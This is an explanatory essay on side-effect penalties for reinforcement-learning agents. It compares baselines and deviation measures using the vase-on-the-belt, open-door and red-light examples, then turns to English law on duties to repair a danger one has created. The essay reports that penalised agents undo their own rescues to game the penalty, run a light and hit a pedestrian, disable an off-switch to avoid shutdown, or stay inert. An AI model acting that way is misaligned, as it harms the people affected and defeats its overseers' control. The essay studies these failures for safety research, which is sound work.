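# Duties to Repair Self-Created Danger and the Undoing of Effects in Side-Effect Penalties for AI Agents

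## What is a side-effect penalty, and why can it make an agent undo its own work?

A side-effect penalty, or impact penalty, is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how far the world departs from a reference state. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward usually describes a task and leaves out nearly everything else that people care about. The penalty is a crude way to make up for these omissions, on the theory that an agent that changes little will also do little damage.

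Some versions of the penalty increase an agent's total reward when it undoes a change it made earlier. This is welcome when a robot shuts a door it had opened on its way out, but not when it reverses what its owner asked it to do. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long debated what a person owes after creating a danger, and their distinctions are relevant to the engineering problem. The engineering comes first because the undoing results from a few design choices that can be stated exactly.

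### The formula and its baselines

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup from the far side of a room. It gets a reward of 1 for returning with the cup, and slightly less if it takes longer. A vase stands on the shortest route. Walking through the vase saves two steps and the reward has no term for vases, so the policy with the highest reward takes the robot through the vase, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

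Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who led much of the early work on the problem, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a side effect is an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. The smashed vase is a side effect by this definition, but breaking eggs to make an omelette is not, because the omelette requires it.

The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the carpet, the cat and everything else nearby would need penalties too. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward a designer intends into a part about the task and a part about the environment. The environment part has to cover everything that should stay as it is, and designers get it wrong far more often than the task part, which is fairly easy to write down. A general penalty for changing things is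 a rough substitute for the environment part. It rests on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves.

Most proposals then fit one formula:

reward at step t = task reward − λ × d(present state, baseline state)

Here d is the deviation measure, the rule that turns the difference between two states into a number. The baseline is the state that d compares with the current one. The factor λ (β in Krakovna's papers) is zero or positive and sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task reward. At zero the agent walks through the vase, and at a high enough value it does nothing. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) loosely interpret λ as how badly the designer thinks the task reward may be misspecified.

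The usual way to choose λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues point out that one reduction too many can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed value with one that an algorithm adjusts while the system runs, and obtains a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. However, λ only scales the penalty, while the baseline and the deviation measure determine what the agent is penalised for.

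The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, called the starting-state baseline. It works well when only the agent changes its environment, but otherwise it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person about to eat a plate of sushi. Eating the sushi would change the starting state, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the plate away, which researchers call interference.

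The initial inaction baseline removes that incentive by comparing the present with the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the empty plate doesn't count as a deviation. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein introduced a slightly different form of this comparison in 2017, using a world in which nobody had ever switched the agent on. The drawback is that a person or a model has to work out what would have happened.

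Turner and colleagues introduced a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline. It compares the result of the agent's latest action with the result of doing nothing at that step. Both results start from the current state of the world, which includes the effects of everything the agent did earlier. The agent is therefore penalized for each action only once, when it takes the action, and receives no penalty for doing nothing.

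Comparing one step at a time misses effects that take longer than a step to appear. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later, the vase is still falling and intact. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. The standard fix is an inaction rollout, a forecast of what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one forecast from the state after the action and another from the state after doing nothing, then measures the difference between their outcomes.

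The correction can be large. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch, and whose only side goal is to stay on. That goal is worth 1/(1 − γ) if the agent disables the switch now and γ/(1 − γ) if it waits one step first, where γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The difference is exactly 1. In a rollout where the agent does nothing throughout, it is shut down and the side goal is worth zero, so the difference becomes 1/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch rises from 1 to 250.

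### Measuring the deviation

One could measure deviation by listing some variables, such as the coordinates of the robot and the vase, and adding up how far each is from its baseline value. But it is hard to decide which variables to include. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) note that every action rearranges a vast number of atoms, almost none of which anybody cares about. The two best-known measures avoid this choice by counting options instead.

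Relative reachability looks at which states the agent can still get to. Write R(x; s) for how easily the agent can reach state s from state x. In the simple, undiscounted version this is 1 if the agent can reach s at all and 0 if it cannot. In the discounted version it is γ raised to the number of steps the trip takes, so distant states count for less. The deviation of the present state x from the baseline b is then

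d(x; b) = the average, over all states s, of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

Smashing the vase makes every state in which the vase is intact unreachable, and the penalty counts all of them. Smashing a second vase makes more states unreachable and increases the penalty. Older penalties measured only whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they reached their maximum with the first vase and added nothing for the second.

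Attainable utility, the measure of Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be unrelated to the task. For each one, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the most reward of that kind it could collect in the long run after taking action a in state s. The penalty is the sum over all i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, divided by a scaling term so that λ has roughly the same meaning across environments. Breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves vases, and spilling paint hinders every goal that involves a clean floor. The auxiliary goals can even be random, and in one of their test worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to stop the agent from causing the side effect. The ability to achieve one goal seems to go along with the ability to achieve many others.

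The two formulas also differ in whether they penalize gains in ability, which matters a good deal for undoing. Relative reachability counts only losses, because of its "max(…, 0)". Attainable utility takes absolute values, so it penalizes the agent for becoming more able to do things as well as less able.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's ability to reach goals, as well as losses, because the agent might otherwise avoid shutdown. If doing nothing leads to the agent being switched off, then preventing the shutdown increases its ability to reach almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. In their test of this case, relative reachability and a losses-only variant of attainable utility both failed for this reason.

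Counting gains also creates a problem for any agent whose task is to prevent something. Krakovna and colleagues show that a symmetric measure, one that gives the same distance in both directions, penalizes an agent as much for preventing an irreversible event as for causing it.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In their example, a vase is riding on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break. The agent's task is to take the vase off the belt, and it receives a one-time reward for doing so. The initial inaction baseline compares the current world with one in which the agent did nothing, where the vase is broken. An intact vase therefore counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

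This example uses the reward of 50 from the original experiment, and the other figures are invented. The agent lifts the vase at the last possible moment, with ten steps left, and λ is 1. The deviation is 1 at every step where the vase's condition (intact or broken) differs from its condition in the baseline world, and 0 otherwise. Getting the vase back onto the belt and over the edge takes three steps.

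If the agent leaves the vase on the floor, the vase is intact for ten steps while its counterpart in the baseline world is broken, so the total is 50 − 10 = 40. If the agent undoes its work by putting the vase back, the two vases differ for three steps and then match for seven, so the total is 50 − 3 = 47, which is 7 points higher.

The 50 appears on both sides and cancels, because the agent keeps that reward whatever happens to the vase afterwards. The gap is 7λ, which is positive for every λ above zero, so no positive value of λ makes "lift it and leave it" the best plan. A weaker penalty shrinks the incentive to put the vase back but doesn't remove it. With a stronger penalty, once λ exceeds about 16.7, 3λ exceeds 50, so lifting the vase and putting it back scores below zero and the agent does best by never touching it.

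Changing the baseline does. The table gives the totals for the same ten steps under all three.

| Baseline | Vase stays off the belt | Vase goes back on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Starting state | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 7 = 43 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollout | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 1 = 49 |

Under the starting-state baseline the reference vase is the one from the beginning of the episode, which was whole, so the agent pays for the seven steps in which its own vase is broken. Under the stepwise baseline, leaving the vase alone is the same as doing nothing and costs nothing. Pushing it back costs 1, because the rollout then ends in a breakage that would not otherwise occur. (Lifting the vase in the first place also costs 1 under this baseline, whichever plan the agent follows afterwards.)

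This behavior is called offsetting, which means acting to cancel a difference that one's own earlier action made to the world. Lindner and colleagues trace bad offsetting to the way people write task rewards. A designer rewards the event that signals completion, such as the vase leaving the belt, but wants the task done for its consequences, such as there being a vase tomorrow. Any realistic task has too many consequences to list. The reward leaves them out, so the penalty treats them like any other disturbance. Naiff and Goel add that the initial inaction baseline pushes the agent to reverse its past actions as far as it can, even when the reversal itself may cause harm.

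Krakovna now attributes much of the problem in this case to the one-time reward. Whether a better reward would fix it is a separate question. With the one-time reward, the baseline and the deviation measure together determine what happens to the vase.

### Tests in gridworlds

Two research groups ran the case on gridworlds, small boards of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. In the version that Krakovna and colleagues built, the belt advances one cell after every action, the episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for pushing the vase off the belt. A second score, hidden from the agent, measures whether the agent did what the designer wanted. It is 50 if the vase ends up whole and 0 if it breaks. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, a basic method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state.

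With the initial inaction baseline and a plain distance measure (the coordinates of the agent and the vase), the hidden score was 0. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. Above a certain penalty weight, it stopped touching the vase, as the arithmetic predicts. The vase stayed safe under every penalty with the starting-state baseline. But in a matching environment with sushi on the belt instead of a vase, the agent took the dish away from the customer under all three starting-state penalties, including the two that did best on the vase.

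Undiscounted relative reachability succeeded in both environments with the initial inaction baseline, although the distance measure had failed with the same baseline. It succeeded because a vase on the floor makes no state unreachable. The agent can still reach the state with the broken vase, so the deviation is zero and there is nothing to offset.

The same penalty also gave the agent no incentive to repair its own accidents. In a small fraction of the sushi episodes, the agent knocked the sushi off the belt by accident and then had no reason to put it back, just as it had no reason to undo its rescue of the vase.

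The immunity also depends on leaving out the discount. Suppose the broken-vase state is three steps away and γ is 0.99. Its reachability is then 0.99³, or about 0.970, compared with 1 in the baseline world, where the vase is already broken. The shortfall is only about 0.03, but the agent is penalized for it at every step until the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues foresaw in 2018 that an agent with a discounted version of the penalty might put the vase back if episodes were long and γ was low.

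Turner and colleagues then observed this undoing in an experiment with a γ of 0.996. They rebuilt the belt as a grid called "Offset", one of five in their test set, with a reward of 1 for rescuing the vase and a hidden deduction of 2 for putting it back. Discounted relative reachability failed, as did attainable utility with the initial inaction baseline. Attainable utility passed with the stepwise baseline, whether it counted both gains and losses or only losses. It also passed with the starting-state baseline, but that variant failed a different grid by stopping a moving pallet that was unrelated to its task. An agent with no side-effect penalty also passed "Offset", because it had no reason to go near the vase again, so the penalty itself caused the misbehaviour in this test.

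In 2019, Krakovna's group followed up with a more systematic comparison that combined the three baselines with several deviation measures, each with and without discounting. It agreed with the "Offset" results and added one more case. Under undiscounted relative reachability, the agent doesn't undo its rescue of the vase if the penalty counts only losses, but it puts the vase back if the penalty also counts gains. Rescuing the vase makes states with an intact vase reachable when they no longer are in the baseline world, and the agent is penalized for that gain.

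| Baseline | Deviation measure | Does the agent put the vase back? | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction | Distance between coordinates | Yes | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Yes | Krakovna's group, 2019 |
| Initial inaction | Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Yes | Turner and colleagues |
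| Initial inaction | Attainable utility, gains and losses | Yes | Turner and colleagues |
| Stepwise inaction | Attainable utility, either way of counting | No | Turner and colleagues |
| Starting state | Attainable utility, gains and losses | No, but it interferes elsewhere | Turner and colleagues |

So the initial inaction baseline makes this kind of undoing possible, but the deviation measure can prevent it. The only measure that did so could not detect any reversible effect.

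These are early results on toy worlds, and they don't show how often a deployed system would undo its work. Krakovna and colleagues computed their penalties with full knowledge of the environment and averaged their results over five runs. Most of the agents in the "Offset" comparison planned with a perfect model of a very small board. The belt environment also had to be adjusted. Krakovna told AXRP that in her first version the agent repeatedly pushed the vase off and on again to collect the reward each time, and that she fixed this by having the belt carry a returned vase out of the agent's reach.

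The experiments do provide a check on the reasoning, which has some value because people in this field easily misjudge what a formula implies. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, admitted in the same conversation that he had once worked through an example on paper and got relative reachability's behaviour completely wrong.

### Turner's ban on offsetting

Alexander Turner, lead author of the attainable-utility work, listed requirements for an impact measure in 2018, before any of the "Offset" runs. One was that the measure should not offset, meaning that it must give the agent no incentive to reduce its impact artificially by making the world more like it was, or more like it would have been. His example was the vase on the belt.

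Turner argued for the ban mostly from that example, but the rest of the list shows why he could hardly have allowed exceptions. He wanted a measure that would stay safe inside an arbitrarily powerful agent and have no easy workarounds. Offsetting looks like an easy workaround, because the agent has its large effect, collects the reward and then brings the measured impact back down. He also wanted the measure to be value-agnostic, meaning that it should work without any information about what people want. Telling a rescued vase from a door left open takes some of that information. A measure without it has to permit both kinds of undoing or forbid both, and Turner chose to forbid both because of the vase example.

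Turner also required that a plan not count as low-impact merely because its last steps would cancel its first ones, since someone may switch the agent off halfway. He asked whether anyone would want "juggling bombs" to count as low-impact so long as the juggler is good. An agent that relies on offsetting a dangerous effect later takes the same risk as the juggler.

The stepwise baseline implements the ban by penalizing each action separately, so a later action never cancels the penalty for an earlier one. That deals with what Turner called ex post offsetting, where the agent acts first and reverses the effects afterwards. He was much less sure about ex ante offsetting, where the agent first builds a device that will rescue the vase and put it back at the press of a button. Allowing such devices in general would bring back nearly all of the problem, with only an extra step for the agent. Forbidding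 them seemed to rule out ordinary useful plans, such as building a self-driving car to take someone to work, if every later movement of the car had to be penalized separately. He left the question open, and has since withdrawn his endorsement of this way of grading impact measures.

Krakovna at first reached a similar verdict by experiment. She told AXRP that after the vase results she thought the stepwise baseline was clearly the better of the two inaction baselines. She changed her mind when she and her co-authors came to think that some offsetting is worth keeping.

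## Why does the stepwise baseline leave the door open and run the red light?

Krakovna explained her change of mind in a July 2020 LessWrong post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, published under her username, Vika. Researchers at the time generally considered the stepwise inaction baseline the best choice. It gives an agent no reason to interfere with other people, and no reason to put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna argued that the baseline prevents the second problem by removing every incentive to undo anything, including dangers the agent created on the way to its goal.

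Her argument is based on two small cases, a door and a red light. The results in both cases follow from the definitions, so a reader can check them by hand. The gridworld experiments she and her co-authors published later that year used other environments.

### The open door

An agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, wind will blow in and knock over a vase. The owner wants the agent to close the door behind it.

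Without an inaction rollout, the stepwise baseline doesn't penalize the agent for the broken vase, just as it doesn't for the one dropped from a high-rise building. With a rollout, the agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door, because the forecast from the open door ends with a broken vase and the forecast from the closed door doesn't. But Krakovna and colleagues showed, by drawing the case as a diagram of states, that this penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, because the forecast assumes that the agent will do nothing further. One step later, the comparison starts from the open door, so a broken vase is now the default outcome. The agent therefore gets no further penalty for walking away, and closing the door wouldn't cancel the penalty it already has.

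Depending on the deviation measure, the stepwise baseline either penalizes the agent for closing the door or gives it no incentive to do so. Krakovna's post mentioned only the lack of incentive, but on AXRP a year later she said that the baseline would penalize closing the door. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent is penalized for saving the vase. If it counts only losses, closing the door doesn't change the penalty, so an agent that loses reward by taking longer will leave the door open.

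Filan had earlier proposed a test case in which an agent builds a nuclear power plant that then pollutes its surroundings, and Krakovna considers it equivalent to the door example. The agent is penalized for the forecast pollution when it builds the plant. After that, the pollution is part of the default, so the agent gains nothing by cleaning it up.

### The red light, state by state

In the second case, an agent drives a car along a straight road from point A to point B and earns a reward for arriving. Once moving, the car keeps its speed, so it continues towards B even if the agent does nothing. On the way there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing. The agent should stop, wait and then accelerate again.

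The car starts at A in state s0, and at s1 the agent can either do nothing or brake. Krakovna labeled the states but gave them no numbers. Suppose that reaching B gives a reward of 1, hitting the pedestrian is a deviation of 10, stopping the car is a deviation of 1, and the car's ordinary movement adds no deviation. The table shows the agent's penalties and rewards under the stepwise baseline with an inaction rollout.

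| Move | Agent's action | Result | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 to s1 | Accelerates | The car rolls towards the red light | 10λ | 0 |
| s1 to s2 | Does nothing | The car runs the light and hits the pedestrian | 0 | 0 |
| s2 to s3 | Does nothing | The car reaches B | 0 | 1 |
| s1 to s4 | Brakes | The car stops and the pedestrian crosses | λ | 0 |
| s4 to s5 | Accelerates | The car passes the light | 0 | 0 |
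| s5 to B | Does nothing | The car reaches B | 0 | 1 |

The penalty in the first row arises because the forecast from the moving car ends in a collision and the forecast from the parked car doesn't. The agent receives a penalty of 10λ for setting off, before the car has hit anyone and regardless of what the agent does later. At s1 the baseline is to do nothing, so doing nothing carries no penalty even though it kills someone. Braking departs from the baseline and is penalized by λ.

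Running the light therefore brings a total of 1 − 10λ, and braking brings 1 − 11λ. Running the light is better by λ, so the agent never brakes at any positive λ. It runs the light when λ is below 0.1. Above that, both totals are negative, so it stays parked at A for a total of zero.

The figure of 1 for stopping, if anything, favours the stepwise baseline. Under a measure that counts gains and losses alike, saving a pedestrian who was forecast to be hit would count as a deviation of about 10, and braking would yield only 1 − 20λ. If the figure for stopping were 0, the two routes would tie, and an agent that discounts later rewards would still take the quicker one.

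Lowering λ from a high starting value fails here because the car runs someone over at the first setting that lets it move.

The parked car has counterparts in experiments. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, finishing the task ended the episode and the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal, so the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished. *RLVP* (2026), a study of verifiable penalties in reinforcement learning, describes a related "inaction trap" in which training on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, reduced task success to zero in every run. It recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for complying, and found that learning was slower and less stable without the credit. The stepwise baseline has no such credit, so an agent that brakes still bears the full 10λ penalty for setting off.

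### The same cases under the other baselines

The initial inaction baseline compares the present with a world in which the car never left A and the pedestrian is unhurt. An agent that runs the light is penalized 10λ at s2 and again at s3, for a total of 1 − 20λ. If it brakes, the pedestrian is unhurt in both worlds. We keep the penalty of λ for stopping so that the comparison is fair, which makes the total 1 − λ. The agent now sets off and brakes for every λ between 0 and 1.

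The door works the same way. In the world where the agent stayed at home, the door is closed and the vase is whole. An agent that leaves the door open pays for the broken vase from the moment it breaks, and an agent that closes the door avoids this. (If the wind only picks up after the agent has reached the store and the episode is over, the designer still needs a forecast from the final state.)

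The starting-state baseline also gets both cases right, because the vase was whole and the pedestrian unhurt when the agent began. But the pedestrian was also on the near side of the road then, so this baseline penalizes the agent when the pedestrian reaches the far side. The agent could lower its penalty by blocking the crossing.

| Baseline | Does the agent close the door and brake? | Does it put the rescued vase back on the belt? | Does it interfere with other processes? |
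|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Initial inaction | Yes | Yes, with a one-time reward and most deviation measures | No |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollout | No | No | No |

Krakovna described the choice between the two inaction baselines as a tradeoff between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, braking doesn't lower an agent's penalty, for the same reason that returning the vase to the belt doesn't. Lindner and colleagues agreed in 2021, and concluded that the field needed a new baseline because the existing inaction baselines either remove all offsetting or permit all of it.

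Krakovna and her co-authors chose to let the agent undo its effects. They recommended the initial inaction baseline and relied on the task reward to protect the rescued vase. This choice is clearly right for the open door and the red light, but it has drawbacks.

Krakovna and colleagues' proof that the initial inaction baseline creates no incentive to interfere holds only where nothing is random. They give the example of a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person is going to knock over the vase, and should avoid breaking it when the person is not. But the agent can't tell from an average over both possibilities which case it is in. In a simulation, the designer can fix the random numbers and rerun the same case without the agent, but this is impossible in a real room.

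The baseline also becomes a worse guide over time. Naiff and Goel point out that other people may have made decisions that rely on a change the agent made long ago, so reversing it could do severe harm. An agent that tears down a bridge ten years after building it is much more likely to upset people's plans than one that shuts a door ten seconds after opening it.

### Forecasts in which the agent stops acting

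Much of the trouble at the red light comes from the rollout, which assumes that the agent never touches the controls again after pressing the accelerator. Lindner and colleagues object that this lets an agent act but doesn't let it plan how to handle what follows.

On a winding road, assuming inaction causes two opposite errors, because doing nothing at a bend means a crash. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) noted in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that such an agent could spill coffee in the car without penalty, since a crash is already the default. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* described the other error, in which the agent may be penalized repeatedly for driving safely, because each turn of the wheel that keeps the car on the road departs from the forecast crash. The commenter added that the agent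 could gain by building a second machine, because the comparison would then work like an inaction baseline that starts when the machine does.

Lindner and colleagues suggest forecasting with the agent's actual plan instead of with inaction. At first this seems to fix the red light problem. If the agent plans to brake, the forecast from the moving car contains no collision, so setting off incurs no penalty. Braking incurs a penalty of λ, which leaves the agent with 1 − λ, compared with 1 − 10λ if it plans to run the light. At A, the agent therefore prefers to brake.

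Once the agent reaches s1, though, it can no longer change the penalty for setting off. Braking still incurs a penalty of λ and rolling on still incurs none, so the agent does better by running the light. An accurate forecast at A would have predicted this change of plan, and the 10λ penalty would apply again. The suggestion therefore works only if something commits the agent to its plan.

Naiff and Goel discuss a version of the stepwise baseline that can make the agent brake. The agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed number of steps, and the penalty compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. If the period covers the crossing, the agent brakes. They observe that this amounts to a short initial inaction baseline. Within the period, the agent again has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, and the penalty misses effects that arrive after the period ends. They think the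 compromise may be worthwhile, because people want many short-term effects undone and an unwanted reversal within a short period may do little harm. That seems reasonable for doors, but it doesn't protect a vase that is still near the belt.

### Armstrong on time-inconsistency

An agent that plans to brake and then changes its mind at the light is time-inconsistent, meaning its later preferences conflict with its earlier ones. In a comment under Krakovna's post, Armstrong wrote that her cases seemed to show that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent. His test for time-inconsistency is whether an agent would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later.

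Even with the ordinary rollout, the red-light agent would give up reward to prevent the collision before setting off. Suppose that before leaving A it can install an automatic brake, which will stop the car at the light whatever the agent does. The forecast from the moving car then contains no collision, so the penalty of 10λ for setting off disappears. With λ below 0.1, the agent would give up any amount of reward less than 10λ to have the brake, but at the light it refuses to give up λ to brake by hand.

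In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns its reward at a blue button. The penalty measures changes in how well the robot could pursue a different goal, pressing a red button. Walking to the blue button changes the robot's distance from the red one, which incurs penalties. If the robot could first make itself unable to move south for long enough, it would incur one penalty for that and none for then walking to the blue button. The robot was never going to move south, so it restricts itself only to change what it could have done.

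He then found the same flaw in the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, and traced it to deviation measures that depend on what the agent could achieve if it tried, such as attainable utility. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world is consistent in the technical sense. But he added that an agent can often get the same result by putting itself into a state where some actions no longer work, which is similar to what the automatic brake does.

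So the objection gives no general reason to prefer one baseline over another, but it still counts against the stepwise baseline in the road example. Under the initial inaction baseline, the automatic brake is worth no more to the agent than the λ it saves by not braking by hand.

### Pedestrians and pigeons

Armstrong also commented that the pedestrian example shows the need for more "semantic structure", by which he meant categories that carry meaning for people. Turning a live pedestrian into a dead one is bad, but turning a pigeon on the road into a pigeon in flight is fine, and a penalty has to distinguish between these two changes.

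Krakovna replied that the example was about the baseline, which she wants to give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set up, whether that effect involves a pedestrian or a pigeon. The deviation measure, not the baseline, should determine how much each effect matters. Measures that count options, such as relative reachability and attainable utility, would penalize the collision more because killing a pedestrian closes off more options than startling a pigeon.

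The arithmetic supports her on the narrow point. Suppose there is a pigeon on the road, and its taking flight counts as a deviation of 0.1. Under the initial inaction baseline, the agent's penalty is at most 0.2λ for driving on and λ for stopping, so it drives on, as it should. Under the stepwise baseline it also drives on, but it would do the same if the pigeon were a child. Better categories would change the numbers in the deviation measure but would not fix this fault in the baseline.

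The broader worry is harder to answer, because everything now depends on whether the 10 and the 0.1 are right. Koen Holtman, who has worked on similar measures, asked under the post whether counting options could capture how people weigh one human life against some number of pigeons or cats. Krakovna said she hadn't meant to rule out meaningful categories, but would like to use as few as possible. She thought an agent might learn them by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner expected that a clean way to stop powerful agents from seeking more power, if one exists, would not need such categories, but that avoiding all side effects would. A penalty based on the agent's own options can't rank pigeons against cats, and would miss a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet.

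By 2021 Krakovna had moved further towards Armstrong's view. She said on the AXRP podcast that a measure with no information about human preferences probably can't be useful, and cited his example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody may care if the water is ordinary, but the owner might care a great deal if it is special. So Armstrong was right about penalties in general, though his comment doesn't refute the argument about the red light.

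### Should the baseline describe what ought to happen?

Adam Shimi, another commenter, asked whether the baseline itself should have a value. In some cases doing nothing leads to something that ought to happen, such as a person eating their lunch, and in others it leads to a death. He suggested that the agent should be penalized for departing from a good default and expected to depart from a bad one.

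Krakovna answered that the baseline describes what happens by default. It is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to prevent them. Specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which these penalties are meant to avoid. Turner asked how anyone would know what should happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes baselines in this field similarly, as reference points for measuring impact rather than standards of performance.

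The reply is a sound defence of the initial inaction baseline, and it also shows what is wrong with the stepwise one. At s1 the car is moving because the agent accelerated, so a baseline that starts from the moving car filters out a collision the agent caused. The stepwise baseline therefore fails by Krakovna's own standard, without any appeal to what ought to happen.

Shimi then proposed comparing both possible next states with the present one. Hitting a pedestrian would presumably be a bigger change than braking, though he admitted the door case was less clear. Turner liked this baseline a lot but said it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown. A running agent loses nearly all its abilities when it lets someone switch it off, and this baseline treats that as an enormous change.

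Turner also suggested training a simpler policy that behaves as an agent normally should and using it in place of doing nothing. If that policy stops at red lights, braking carries no penalty and running the light carries a penalty of 10λ. If it also closes doors and leaves rescued vases alone, it handles the other cases too. But nearly all the work then goes into training the simpler policy, and whoever trains it has to decide what normal behaviour is. Lindner and colleagues consider designing a safe default from expert knowledge and warn that this can take a long time and isn't always feasible.

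Shimi's question is strongest when the agent didn't create the danger. Suppose a human driver hands over the wheel at s1, with the car already rolling towards the light, and the agent's episode begins there. If the agent does nothing from the start, the car hits the pedestrian, so the initial inaction baseline includes the collision. The agent therefore gets no penalty for letting it happen and a penalty of λ for braking. Lindner and colleagues use a handover like this to argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues explicitly deny that this is its purpose. In the comments, Krakovna compared doing nothing to never having been deployed, in which case the agent isn't responsible if someone dies in the meantime.

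That may be a fair account of what the agent caused, but it is a poor specification for a driver. Of the three baselines, only the starting state gives the agent a reason to brake after a handover, because its penalty doesn't depend on who set the car in motion. For the same reason, it also leads the agent to interfere with someone eating lunch.

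## What does the criminal law demand of someone who has started a danger?

The initial inaction baseline doesn't penalize an agent for a collision that someone else set in motion before the agent took over. English criminal law starts from much the same position. In the Court of Appeal's *Evans, R v* (2009), the Lord Chief Justice said that a fit adult with no existing responsibility for a child may watch him drown in shallow water, even if the child is within easy reach. English civil law is similar. *Liability for Nonfeasance; a comparative study* quotes the senior judge Lord Diplock's view that the priest and the Levite, who walk past the wounded man in the parable of the Good Samaritan, would have incurred no civil liability in English law.

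A court has to find a legal duty to act before it can convict someone for doing nothing. The usual defence of this rule is that it protects liberty. Reed and Sarahne (2021), in *Anglo-American Perspectives on Omissions Liability*, argue that punishing people for what they fail to do typically restricts their freedom more than forbidding particular acts. The duty to act may come from a statute, a contract, a family relationship, a decision to take on someone's care, or having created the danger.

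### The smouldering mattress

The leading English case on self-created danger is *Regina v Miller*, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided in March 1983. Miller had been sleeping in an empty house. One night he came back from drinking, lay down on his mattress, lit a cigarette and fell asleep. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, went into the next room and fell asleep again. The house caught fire, and rescuers had to get him out. He told the police that he had nothing to put the fire out with, so he just left it.

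Prosecutors charged him with arson under the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which covers anyone who intentionally or recklessly damages another person's property by fire. A jury convicted him, and he received six months in prison.

Most people would think Miller guilty, but the legal basis for convicting him isn't obvious. *A Comment on R. v. Miller* (Ziff, 1984) explains that a serious crime needs both guilty conduct (the "actus reus") and a guilty state of mind (the "mens rea"), and that the two must coincide. Otherwise an accident could become a crime merely because the person was glad of it afterwards. Miller was asleep when he set the mattress alight, and by the time he was reckless about the fire, all he did was walk away from it. According to the summary in ICLR's *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), the question was whether an unintentional act combined with an intentional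 omission was enough for the offence.

Lord Diplock, who had excused the priest and the Levite, gave the only opinion and upheld the conviction. He thought part of the difficulty came from the Latin term "actus reus", which suggests action and so leads lawyers to suppose, wrongly, that a failure to act can't be a crime. He saw failing to deal with a danger as a kind of conduct too, and found "no rational ground" for exempting it when the person had created the danger and had a guilty state of mind.

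On this view it doesn't matter when the person finds out that he has created a risk, as long as the damage isn't yet complete and he can still prevent or reduce it. Miller found out while the fire was still confined to his mattress.

### One long act or a new duty

The lawyers in the case argued over two explanations of how a man can be guilty of a fire he started in his sleep. Glanville Williams, a leading academic criminal lawyer, supported the view that Miller's conduct was one continuing act, which became criminal once he knew about the fire. J. C. Smith, another academic, thought Miller acquired a new duty when he discovered the danger, and broke that duty by going to bed next door.

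The idea of a continuing act was familiar from *Fagan v Commissioner of Metropolitan Police*, decided in 1968 and reported in 1969. Gabrielle Watson's *Criminal Law (Law Moderations) Preparatory work* (2020), a set of readings for new Oxford law students, reprints the judgments. A constable was showing Vincent Fagan where to park when Fagan stopped his car with a wheel on the constable's foot. The constable told him to get off, but Fagan swore at him and said he could wait. The engine stopped, and Fagan reversed only after several more requests. The court that heard the evidence couldn't decide whether he had driven onto the foot deliberately, but it was sure that he had deliberately left the car there.

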